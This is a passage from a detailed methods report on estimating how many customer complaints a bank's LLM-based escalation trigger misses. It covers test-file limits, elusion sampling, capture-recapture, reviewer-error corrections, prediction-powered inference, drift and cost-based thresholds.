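When every test passes, p is 1 and the error bar shrinks to zero, as if the trigger were certainly perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the formula for small test sets. In their simulations with 100 tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 50 passes out of 50 allows a miss rate of up to 7.1%. (This is higher than 5.8% because a Wilson interval has two ends and leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at each.)

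### Which complaints the limit covers

The 6% limit applies only to the population from which the test complaints were randomly drawn. If the file's author includes only open complaints, trigger A, which catches no indirect ones, passes all 50 tests but still misses 40% of the bank's real complaints. A longer file of the same kind would be more misleading, because 5,000 open complaints would lower the limit to 0.06% while the trigger would still miss 40% of real complaints.

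The calculation also assumes that nobody adjusted the trigger to fit the test messages. If the staff edit the trigger until all 50 messages pass, they will get a perfect score even if the trigger fails on other messages. They need new messages to test the edited trigger.

Gardner et al. and Röttger et al. both describe their tests as having only "negative predictive power". A failed test reveals a weakness in the trigger, but a passed test rules out only that particular weakness.

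### Six hundred messages from thirty templates

Templates make it easy to write a long file. The bank can make 20 messages from "You've charged me for [product] twice" by changing the product. Thirty such templates give 600 messages, and the rule of three gives a limit of 0.5%.

But a trigger that handles one version of a template will probably handle the other 19. If it always did, the file would amount to 30 tests and the limit would be 9.5%. The truth usually lies in between. With k messages per template and a correlation r between the results within a template:

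effective number of tests = n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.5, the 600 messages are worth about 57 independent ones, and if r is 0.1, about 207.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of grouping on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping tripled the error bar, so the questions provided only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent ones. This correction doesn't help if the trigger passes every test, because the error bar is zero with or without it. The cautious choice is then to count each template, rather than each message, as one test.

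Filling in templates is still worthwhile because the inserted word sometimes affects a classifier's accuracy. One of the BERT classifiers tested in HateCheck classified 35% of the template sentences correctly when they mentioned women, but 69% to 74% when the same sentences mentioned any of six other groups.

### Conversations in the file

Single messages can't represent a complaint that builds over several turns, and HateCheck leaves out anything that depends on context. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tests models on 300 realistic business policies in conversations designed to pressure them, and reports that leading models followed the policies much less well over several turns.

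Judges can also miss problems in long transcripts. Dev and colleagues had a language model edit 16 records of AI agents at work so that each broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of these violations but wrongly flagged only one of 16 records edited to comply. These samples are small. People also had to correct 14 of the 16 rule-breaking records before they were usable, so the bank will probably need people to help produce good test conversations.

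Written-out conversations work well for testing a separate judge, which can read them as they stand, but less well for in-line detection, because the agent being tested writes its own replies. If the customer's scripted third message is "I've already given you the date" and the agent never asked for one, the test no longer makes sense.

### One run is one draw

Because of jitter, a judge may pass every test in the file on one run and fail some on the next. Suppose the file contains five borderline complaints and the judge catches each one 80% of the time. It will catch all five in only 33% of runs. If the bank blocks a release after any failure, it will block two releases in three for this reason alone. If the staff rerun the file until it passes, they'll need about three attempts on average, and the eventual pass won't show that the judge is any more reliable.

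Miller recommends running each item (here, a test message) several times and averaging the results. In his example, where the items range evenly from very hard to very easy, two runs cut the variance of the overall score by a third and four cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because repeating the same items doesn't add new ones.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, just to get steadier results. If the judge catches a complaint 60% of the time at the normal setting, it might catch it every time in the lower-temperature test but still only 60% of the time with live customers.

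Old results don't carry over to a new model, even one from the same family. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini handed decisions to a person at confidence thresholds 38 percentage points apart. Their tasks concerned escalation based on doubt, but there is no reason to assume that models differ less in what they classify as a complaint. After an update, the bank should rerun the file and compare the verdicts message by message, not just the totals.

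### Simulated customers

A simulated customer is a language model that plays a customer. It avoids the problem of the rigid script because it responds to whatever the agent writes. NatWest's team had no labelled chats, so it built its simulated customer from telephone transcripts and old case records. Atreya and colleagues report that the simulated messages mirrored real customers' conversations, but they give no figures.

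Test messages probably differ from real ones in several ways, each of which would make the trigger look better than it is. People talking to a clerk on the phone use longer sentences than people typing to a bot, and the frustrated users in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' study typed only about three words at a time. A model told to play a customer annoyed about a fee will probably mention the annoyance, in complete and correctly spelled sentences, but the bank is worried about customers who don't mention it. Real customers also give up and leave, while simulated ones do so only if their instructions allow it. And if the same model plays the customer and judges the conversation, it will tend to write sarcasm that it can recognise.

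The bank can measure the gap by having reviewers label real and simulated complaints in the same way, then comparing the trigger's recall on the two. If the trigger catches 95% of the simulated complaints and 60% of the real ones, the simulation is still useful for finding regressions, but the bank shouldn't quote the 95% as the trigger's recall on real complaints. Finding enough real complaints is difficult because, at a base rate of 0.5%, a reviewer will find about five in 1,000 chats.

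## How can missed cases be counted in live conversations?

The bank can measure the trigger's precision by reading the month's 1,295 alarms, but to estimate its recall, somebody also has to read some of the 98,705 conversations that raised no alarm. Only about two in 1,000 of those conversations contain a complaint, so most of the reading will find none.

### The elusion test

Suppose staff choose 3,000 of the unflagged conversations at random and find six complaints. If the others contain complaints at the same rate:

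estimated misses = 6/3,000 × 98,705 ≈ 197

estimated recall = 300 / (300 + 197) ≈ 60%

This is very close to the truth, but the bank has no way of knowing that. Six finds in 3,000 are compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 0.07% to 0.44%. That means between 72 and 430 misses in the month, so the 95% interval for recall runs from 41% to 81%. More reading narrows the interval slowly:

| Unflagged conversations read | Complaints found | Hours, at one minute each | 95% interval for recall |
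|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 17 | 30% to 93% |
| 3,000 | 6 | 50 | 41% to 81% |
| 12,000 | 24 | 200 | 51% to 70% |

The bank could spread the 12,000 over four months, but the result would then be a four-month average and could hide a recent decline.

American lawyers call this an elusion test, because it looks for documents that eluded the search. They use it when a company searches its own files for evidence that its opponent has requested. The opponent can't check the search because, as Oard and colleagues point out, it doesn't know what the files contain. The law firm Sidley describes the test as a review of a random sample from the "null set", which consists of the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers read and set aside. In the patent dispute it was discussing, over a cooling fan worn round the neck, the plaintiff had to redo part of its search and run such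 a test. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports on another case, in which a judge ordered the test for a keyword search and opened the ruling with Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known unknowns. (Blair and Maron had sampled unretrieved documents in 1985, but from selected sets.)

e-Discovery Team's *Introducing “ei-Recall”* (2015) turns the sample into a range for recall in the same way as the bank does, with the number of relevant documents found on top of two fractions, one for each end of the range. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. That puts the number missed between 60 and 810, and recall between 83% and 99%.

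This range is much narrower than the bank's, although the sample is about a third of the size. The lawyers had already found 4,000 relevant documents, so even 810 misses would not lower their recall much. With only 300 complaints caught, the same 60 to 810 misses would put the bank's recall between 27% and 83%. A sample large enough for a court may be far too small to measure recall for a rare escalation condition.

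The count of 300 caught complaints can also be wrong. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the null set can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. If a second review of the bank's alarms showed that only 250 of the 300 were complaints, estimated recall would fall from 60% to 56%. The bank should also mix flagged and unflagged conversations and hide which are which, because reviewers may read less carefully if they know that the trigger didn't fire.

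### Reading more where misses are likely

If staff read a random sample of unflagged conversations, they spend nearly all their time on questions about card limits and opening hours. Stratified sampling makes better use of their time. A second scorer, such as a different language model, ranks the unflagged conversations by how much they resemble complaints, and staff read a large share of those ranked highest and a small share of the rest.

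Suppose the second scorer picks out 5,000 suspicious conversations, and staff divide their 3,000 readings equally:

| Group | Conversations | Read | Complaints found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 5,000 | 1,500 | 54 | 180 |
| All others | 93,705 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

Simply scaling up the 54 finds from all 3,000 readings would give 1,777 misses, because the sample contains far too many suspicious conversations. The Horvitz–Thompson formula corrects for this by dividing each find by its chance of selection, π:

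estimated misses = 1/π₁ + 1/π₂ + … (one term for each complaint found)

Each suspicious conversation had a 1,500/5,000, or 0.3, chance of being sampled, so each complaint found in that group counts as 3.33, and the 54 found there count as 180. Each of the other conversations had only a 0.016 chance, so a complaint found there would count as about 62. With 300 complaints caught and an estimated 180 missed, estimated recall is 300/480, or 62.5%.

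The bank now knows the number of misses in the suspicious group fairly well, to within about 40, but knows much less about the other group. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 1,500 conversations still allows a miss rate of 0.2%, or about 187 misses among 93,705, which would put recall at 45%. The extra effort has ruled out the highest recall figures from the simple elusion test, since a recall of 81% would require only 70 misses in total, but it has hardly changed the lowest. Reading 500 conversations in the suspicious group and 2,500 in the other would lower the limit to 112 if the other group again showed no misses, but the count of suspicious misses would then be uncertain by nearly 80.

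The method helps more when the second scorer has different weaknesses from the trigger. If both take "lovely" at face value, the sarcastic complaints stay in the large group, where staff rarely look. The reweighted estimate would still be right on average, but in any one month it would be too low if staff happened to find none of these complaints and too high if they found one or two. The bank must therefore keep sampling the large group even after several months without finding any.

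Stratified sampling also helps staff find more of the customers who are still waiting for a response to their complaints. In this example, they find 54 instead of six.

### Complaints that turn up elsewhere

Some customers whose complaint the trigger missed will complain again by letter, in a branch or to the ombudsman. The bank can look up the earlier chats of everyone who complains in these ways and check whether the trigger fired. If 50 of the month's chats were followed by a formal complaint elsewhere, and the trigger fired in 25 of them, estimated recall is 50%.

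Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish. They tag some, release them, and later see what share of a new catch has tags. Here the trigger does the tagging, and the outside record is the second catch:

estimated total = caught by trigger × in outside record / in both = 300 × 50 / 25 = 600

This capture–recapture estimate is 600 complaints for the month, 300 of them missed. The method takes far less work than reading 3,000 chats, but with only 50 cases, the 95% interval for recall is about 36% to 64%, even if the method's main assumption holds.

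That assumption is that a complaint's chance of reaching the outside record has nothing to do with whether the trigger caught it. It probably fails, because customers who write bluntly are easier for the trigger to catch and more likely to take the matter further. Suppose the month's 500 complaints divide like this:

| Wording | Complaints | Caught by the trigger | Later made elsewhere | In both |
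|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 300 | 240 | 40 | 32 |
| Indirect | 200 | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 50 | 35 |

Recall estimated from the outside record is 70% (35/50), higher than the true 60%, because the polite customers whom the trigger misses also never write to the ombudsman. If the bank has enough cases, it can calculate recall separately for plain and indirect wording and weight the results by how common each is, but it then needs to estimate how many complaints are indirect.

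The estimate can also err in the other direction, because a customer whom the trigger sends to a person may get the problem solved and have no reason to complain again. Suppose one in ten missed customers later complains elsewhere, but only one in twenty of those who reached a person does. The record would then contain 20 missed customers and 15 caught ones, for an estimated recall of 43%. The bank can't assume that the two errors cancel, or that the estimate is an upper or lower limit.

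Somebody also has to read each of these chats to check whether it contained a complaint. A customer may have asked a neutral question in May and become angry about the answer in June. A reasonable recipient would have seen no complaint in the May chat, so the trigger didn't miss anything.

Matching the records is difficult. In the United States, consumers can complain about a financial company to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards most complaints to the company. In 88% of the credit reporting complaints the CFPB forwarded in 2025, consumers said they had already tried to resolve the issue with the company (*Consumer Response Annual Report*, 2026). The CFPB adds that companies' figures for this earlier contact differ from consumers'. Some consumers may be exaggerating, but a company also won't record complaints it doesn't recognise.

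### Planted conversations

The bank can also have staff or hired testers pose as customers and send test messages to the live service. Since the bank knows which of these conversations contain a complaint, nobody has to search for the complaints.

Planted conversations are the best way to check that the whole process works. A complaint may set off the trigger correctly but go to a queue that nobody watches, and testing the trigger alone would not detect this. Planted conversations also give early warning of faults. If the trigger normally catches 18 of the 20 complaints planted each day and one day catches only nine, something has probably broken.

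As with a test file, though, the share caught depends on which complaints the bank plants. Suppose the trigger catches 90% of plain complaints and 30% of indirect ones. It will score 60% if half the planted complaints are indirect, but 78% if only one in five is. Reusing the wording of real missed complaints, with the personal details changed, makes the planted ones more realistic. But the bank can only reuse misses that somebody found, so the most obscure ones will still be absent.

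A tester also can't easily imitate a long relationship with the bank. The customer who sarcastically mentions the third month of a fee has three months of charges on the account, but an agent that looks up a tester's account may find none. The bank must label planted conversations so that it can remove them from its complaint figures, but it must hide the label from the trigger and the agent. Planted complaints also take up staff time, which is a reason to keep the number small.

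### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers make mistakes, which the discussion so far has ignored. Someone who reads 2,000 chats a week will miss some complaints and record others that aren't there. Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard solution is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978.

Let θ be the true share of unflagged conversations that contain a complaint. Reviewers recognise a share s of these complaints, and they wrongly mark a share f of the harmless conversations. The share they mark in total is:

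p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

The bank's reviewers marked six of 3,000, so p is 0.2%. Suppose they recognise 80% of complaints. The result then depends on how often they mark a harmless conversation:

| Harmless conversations wrongly marked | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 247 | 55% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 185 | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 124 | 71% |
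| 1 in 500 | 0 | 100% |

If reviewers wrongly marked one conversation in 500 as a missed case, they would report six missed cases in 3,000 conversations even if the trigger had missed none. Even this small error rate could make a good trigger look poor, and the bank would have to check thousands of harmless conversations to measure that rate.

Making f almost zero is much easier, because two senior colleagues can recheck all six conversations that a reviewer marks. If they confirm all six, the bank has to correct only for overlooked complaints, which gives 197/0.8, or 247 misses.

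To estimate s, the bank can hide known complaints in the pile that reviewers read. If they find 40 of 50, s is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 90%. From this source of error alone, the estimate of 247 could be as low as 219 or as high as 299, and having only six finds adds further uncertainty. The known complaints should be indirect, because reviewers may overlook a polite complaint even if they recognise every angry one.

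The correction doesn't help where competent reviewers disagree about what counts as a complaint. When many of the cases found are doubtful, the bank should report recall under both a strict and a lenient reading of the rule.

### When a language model reads everything

A language model can read all 98,705 unflagged conversations overnight. Suppose the bank uses one that recognises 70% of the missed complaints and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations. The model will flag 140 of the 200 missed complaints and 985 harmless conversations, or 1,125 in total. If the bank counted all 1,125 as missed complaints, it would estimate its trigger's recall at 21%.

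Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate s and f from a smaller calibration set labelled by people, and their confidence interval allows for uncertainty in both. In a simulation with a judge that recognised 90% of positives and wrongly flagged 30% of negatives, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did.

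With the exact error rates, the correction turns the bank's 1,125 back into 200. But if the share of harmless conversations that the model wrongly flags is measured on the calibration set as 0.9% instead of the true rate of 1%, the estimate becomes 343, and at 1.1% it becomes 57. To measure the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, staff would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations, more than ten times as many as they would read for the elusion test.

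Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than direct review using the same amount of human effort. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half the cases are positive. With a miss rate of 0.2%, by their formula, the judge must be right about 99.8% of the time on both complaints and harmless conversations to beat direct review. Even on an easier problem, where people chose the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human review, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark.

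Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of reading differently. The model labels every conversation, people label a random sample, and the sample shows by how much the model overcounts:

estimate = share flagged by the model − (share flagged by the model in the sample − share marked by people in the sample)

In the bank's 3,000 conversations, the model flags 34 and staff find six complaints, so the model overcounts by 28. Scaled up to all unflagged conversations, the overcount is 921. Subtracting this from the model's count of 1,125 gives an estimate of 204 missed complaints. This method doesn't require estimating the model's error rates separately, and the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the model is.

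For the bank, though, this version is much less precise than the plain elusion test, which ignores the model. The number of false flags in the sample varies by chance, and one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 33 misses. According to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the variance would be about five times that of the elusion test.

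Multiplying the model's labels by a weight λ fixes this problem. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the weighted estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. For the bank's model, the best weight is about 0.12, which improves precision as much as adding about 270 human readings to the 3,000. With a model that recognised 90% of missed complaints and wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 1,000, the 3,000 readings would give an estimate as precise as nearly 7,000 readings without a model.

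Published results for common outcomes fall between these two. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) added Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements to 30 human annotations of search results. This reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human annotations alone would have achieved. The bank can work out its own gain before hiring reviewers by using the formulas and software in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate how many human labels it needs. If the model's labels carry no information, the formulas give the same number as an ordinary human review.

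### Choosing between the two corrections

The choice between prediction-powered inference and the Rogan–Gladen correction depends on where the human-labelled conversations come from. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples if the labelled conversations are a random sample of the same traffic. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen when the labelled set comes from another time or source and has a different share of positives, because prediction-powered inference can then be biased.

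Suppose the bank labels a random sample in March, when the trigger misses 200 complaints. By June, a new fee has raised the misses to 400, but the bank reuses the March sample. The model from the example would flag 138 more conversations than in March. Prediction-powered inference would add these 138 to March's 200 and estimate 338 misses. Rogan–Gladen would correctly estimate 400, because the model still flags 70% of complaints and 1% of other conversations.

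If the new complaints are also worded differently, the model may detect only 50% of them, and then Rogan–Gladen with the March figures fails too. Drawing a new random sample each month avoids both problems. The bank should then use prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight, or the plain elusion test if its model is no better than the first one above.

A related mistake can distort comparisons between two versions of the agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one calibration set for both can create a false difference if the judge makes different errors on each. For example, if a new agent apologises more, the judge might flag complaints that users never made. The bank would need human-labelled conversations from both versions.

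Reviewers also have to stick to the sampling plan. A reviewer who finds a complaint about a lost card will be tempted to search for similar ones. This is a good way to help customers, but it biases the estimate if the extra cases go into the same count. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, though newer ones allow the choice of cases to depend on earlier results. The simplest solution is to record the extra cases separately.

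### When the complaints change

An estimate of recall also goes out of date because of changes that statisticians call drift. The company that supplies the trigger's model may update it, the bank may introduce a new fee, or customers may start writing differently.

The CFPB received about 1,657,600 complaints in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reported in May that 2026 was on pace to exceed 2025's record. In its annual report, the CFPB links the growth to large language models and AI agents that "empower bad actors to flood the system" with duplicate and spurious complaints, but it gives no figure for how many complaints AI wrote.

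The evidence that AI caused the growth is weak. In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB listed AI tools as only one of several overlapping causes, along with credit repair firms and social media influencers. Almost all the growth came from complaints about credit reports, which made up 88% of the 2025 total. About 104,000 complaints, or 1.6% of the total, were about checking and savings accounts. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud, but one credit reporting agency made more than 90% of those returns.

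Other public bodies describe the same trend. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand for government services that someone credible had attributed to AI. Government officials made 58 of these attributions. Ten of the surges were in complaints to regulators. Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused the surges or to measure its effect. In almost all cases, people used a language model only to write the text.

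For the bank's trigger, the wording matters more than the number. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and Bae, which found that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT and that the language of these complaints differs measurably from that of others. A customer who asks an assistant to write to the bank may send three formal paragraphs naming the fee, the loss and the remedy, which almost any trigger should catch easily.

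Recall can therefore rise without any improvement for the customers the trigger was missing. Suppose the bank receives 500 openly worded, AI-written complaints in addition to its usual 500, and the trigger catches all the new ones. Recall rises from 60% to 80%, but the trigger still misses 200 of the usual complaints. The bank should track the estimated number of misses as well as recall, and calculate recall separately for terse and formal messages. An AI assistant could also lower recall by rewriting an angry draft as a courteous question.

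Outside researchers will find it harder to follow these changes. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaint texts that the CFPB had published. In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing such texts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026). It considered their public value minimal and said they could mislead people and harm companies' reputations. A bank still receives the complaints made against it but can no longer compare their wording with that of complaints about other companies.

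### How quickly the bank would notice

A monthly elusion test is slow to detect even large changes in the number of misses. With 200 misses a month, reviewers find about six in a sample of 3,000. If the bank investigates whenever they find 11 or more, chance alone will cause an investigation about once every 23 months while misses stay at 200. If misses double to 400, reviewers will find about 12 on average, and the bank will have about a two-in-three chance of noticing in the first month.

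Figures that cover every conversation reveal changes sooner. The language model that reads all the unflagged conversations normally flags about 1,125, and chance moves that number by about 65 either way. A rise to 1,300 would therefore show at once that something had changed, but the cause would be unclear. The provider might have updated the model, or customers might have begun to discuss a new product in words that the model misclassifies. The bank can also track the number of alarms, the average length of messages and the share of planted complaints caught. When any of these figures shifts, staff can immediately read an extra random sample.

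Reviewers' standards can also change over time. After a month of reading furious messages, a reviewer may label a mildly annoyed customer as content. The bank can have reviewers relabel the same 200 conversations every few months, without telling them which ones they have seen before, to check whether a fall in the number of misses came from the trigger or from a change in the reviewers' standards.

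### Privacy and the right to read

Every method here requires somebody to read customers' conversations with a machine. Bank chats include details of debts, illnesses and divorces, and nearly all the customers in an elusion sample had no complaint that would give anyone a reason to read theirs. European and British data protection law requires a company to have a lawful basis for using personal data, to tell people how it uses the data, and to use no more than it needs. These rules favour stratified sampling, which finds more complaints per conversation read, and discourage keeping a large archive in case it proves useful.

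Removing names and account numbers before review loses little information that reviewers need. Removing every amount and date would lose more, because a reviewer can recognize "You said Thursday. It's Monday." as a complaint only if both days are visible. Having a language model do most of the reading doesn't remove the privacy problem either, because the model reads all 98,705 conversations instead of 3,000, possibly on another company's computers.

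Letting customers refuse review protects them but can bias the estimate. Suppose a fifth of the customers in unflagged conversations refuse, and missed complaints are twice as common among them because unhappy people trust the bank less. Scaling up a sample of the others to everyone would give about 167 misses instead of the true 200, raising the estimated recall to 64%. The bank can report the share who refused so that readers know how many conversations the sample left out.

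Deleting chats quickly is another problem, because a customer may complain to the ombudsman months later. The bank could delete the text but keep a record of whether the trigger fired. It would then know if the trigger had not fired for someone who later complained, but nobody could check whether the chat had contained a complaint. Keeping the full text of a small random sample for longer would let reviewers check some of these cases.

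## How should thresholds, combinations and timing be chosen?

Once the bank knows roughly how many complaints it misses, it can decide how many extra false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer. Suppose a false alarm costs £5 of staff time, and a missed complaint costs £500 in harm to the customer and later compensation. The current trigger's 995 false alarms then cost about £5,000 a month, and its 200 misses cost £100,000.

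### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a conversation meets the condition, c_f the cost of a false alarm and c_m the cost of a miss. If the bank escalates, its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_f. If it doesn't, its expected cost is p × c_m. Escalating is cheaper when:

p × c_m > (1 − p) × c_f

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the rule in this form. If a false alarm costs £5 and a miss costs £500, the cut-off is 5/505, or about 1%. The bank should therefore escalate even a conversation that is 98% likely to be harmless, because 100 false alarms cost the same as one miss.

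Staff time spent on a real complaint also costs money, so the £500 should be the extra cost of missing the complaint compared with passing it on. Elkan warns in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that people often get such figures wrong by measuring different costs from different starting points.

The £500 cost of a miss is a guess, and the cut-off depends heavily on it. If a miss costs £50, the cut-off is 9%. If it costs £1,000, the cut-off is 0.5%, the same as the base rate, so the bank would escalate any conversation that looked even slightly more like a complaint than average.

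### When a score is not a probability

The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about one in 100 of the conversations scoring 0.01 really are complaints. A classifier trained on equal numbers of complaints and other conversations will score far too high in live use, where complaints are rare. Elkan proves how to correct for a change in base rate. In terms of odds:

live odds = odds implied by the score × (base-rate odds in live use / base-rate odds in training)

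The odds of a complaint at the bank are 1 to 199 in live use and 1 to 1 in training, so the bank has to divide the odds implied by each score by 199. A 1% chance of a complaint then corresponds to a score of about 0.67. If the bank applied the 1% cut-off to the uncorrected scores, it would escalate conversations with as little as a one in 20,000 chance of being complaints, which probably includes almost every conversation. The correction assumes that only the proportion of complaints has changed, not how customers word them.

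Ling and Sheng describe an alternative that needs only a good ranking. The bank tries many cut-offs on labelled conversations, adds up the cost of the mistakes at each one and keeps the one with the lowest total. But 10,000 labelled conversations contain only about 50 complaints, so a few unusual ones could change the chosen cut-off considerably.

### Telling a model what mistakes cost

It would be simpler to state the costs in the model's instructions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or ask a person. It also received the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases. A wrong answer again cost four times as much as asking, so the model should have asked whenever that accuracy was below 75%. The table shows how often two models made the right choice:

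| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to nearly 100%, even on a type of prediction that wasn't in the training examples. But when the accuracy figure was left out, its score fell to about 84% on two of the data sets. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but used an accuracy figure it had made up.

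The percentages don't carry over to complaints, because the experiment concerns uncertainty-based escalation. But the hard part of applying the cost rule is still getting a trustworthy probability, since ordinary code can easily do the arithmetic. The bank should therefore have the model estimate the probability but leave the cut-off to code, and it should check the model's estimates against labelled conversations.

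### When there are more alarms than staff can handle

Suppose a cut-off of 1% raises the bank's recall to 80% and its false alarms to 5,000. The monthly cost of mistakes falls from about £105,000 to £75,000, but staff now receive 5,400 alarms instead of 1,295. At ten minutes each, that is 900 hours of work, and if the team has only 600, the backlog will keep growing.

Waiting times rise steeply even before that point. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI output. In their formula, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 4 at 80% of capacity and 19 at 95%. A false alarm in a busy queue therefore costs more than £5, because it also delays the real complaints behind it.

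Under the cost rule, the cut-off rises with the cost of a false alarm. Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar result for reviewers, who rationally check fewer cases as the queue grows. This is worrying because the queue may be longest when the most customers have something to complain about, such as when the bank's payments fail.

An average workload can hide periods when people must review far more cases. In a test on one fraud data set, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) finds that people would have had to review 46% of cases on average, but all of them in at least one in twenty periods.

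Another approach is to set the threshold by how many alerts staff can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for intensive care, recommends agreeing on an alert budget with the staff before anyone trains the model. In its example, a unit that produces 120 scores a day and accepts two alerts can flag at most 1.7% of them. A bank that can handle 60 alarms a day could pass on the 60 highest-scoring conversations. It should still calculate what the cost rule would recommend, because the difference shows what more staff would be worth. Here, handling all 5,400 alarms would save about £30,000 a month after paying for the time spent on false ones.

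That saving depends on staff treating the last alarm as carefully as the first. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a finding that clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. With 5,000 false alarms and 400 correct ones, the bank's staff would see more than twelve false alarms for every real complaint flagged. If so many false alarms led them to dismiss three in ten of those complaints, recall would fall from 80% to 56%.

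### Two triggers with the same blind spots

The bank could also add another trigger and escalate whenever either one fires. If each has a recall of 60% and their misses are independent, both miss a complaint 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%. If they miss the same complaints, recall stays at 60%.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about two independent ones. If the misses of the bank's two triggers were equally correlated, the triggers would together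 catch about 75% of complaints instead of 84%.

Using a second judge from a different company may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

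Triggers that work in different ways may make fewer of the same errors. *Theoria* (2026) compares a method that checks solutions step by step with two judges that read each solution as a whole. At least one of the three methods made an error on 15 problems, but all three made errors on only two. This is a small sample, and a bank needs to know which complaints its own triggers miss.

A keyword list and an LLM judge work very differently, and on plain complaints they can cover for each other. The list always finds "I want to complain", even in the middle of a long chat where the judge might overlook it. The judge understands "I want to make a complant", which the list misses. But both often miss indirect complaints. Suppose their misses are independent within each kind of complaint:

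| Wording | Complaints | Caught by the list | Caught by the judge | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 300 | 240 | 240 | 288 |
| Indirect | 200 | 10 | 60 | 67 |
| Total | 500 | 250 | 300 | 355 |

Together, the list and the judge have a recall of 71%, below the 80% that their separate totals would predict if they were independent. Adding the list to the judge catches 48 more plain complaints but only seven more indirect ones. To find more of the indirect ones, the bank would do better to add a trigger that uses other information, such as a fee charged twice or a customer's third chat in a week.

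### A cheap filter before the judge

Running a judge on every conversation costs money, so the bank might use a cheap classifier to pass on only the suspicious ones. Complaints that this filter misses never reach the judge, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the filter's. If the filter is a keyword list with 60% recall, the system's recall is 60% even with a perfect judge.

Suppose the filter catches 90% of complaints and flags 10% of harmless conversations, while the judge catches 80% and flags 1%. If their errors are independent, the designs compare as follows:

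| Design | Recall | False alarms | Conversations the judge reads | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 995 | 100,000 | £55,000 |
| Filter, then judge | 72% | 100 | 10,400 | £70,500 |
| Escalate if either fires | 98% | 10,850 | 89,600 | £59,200 |

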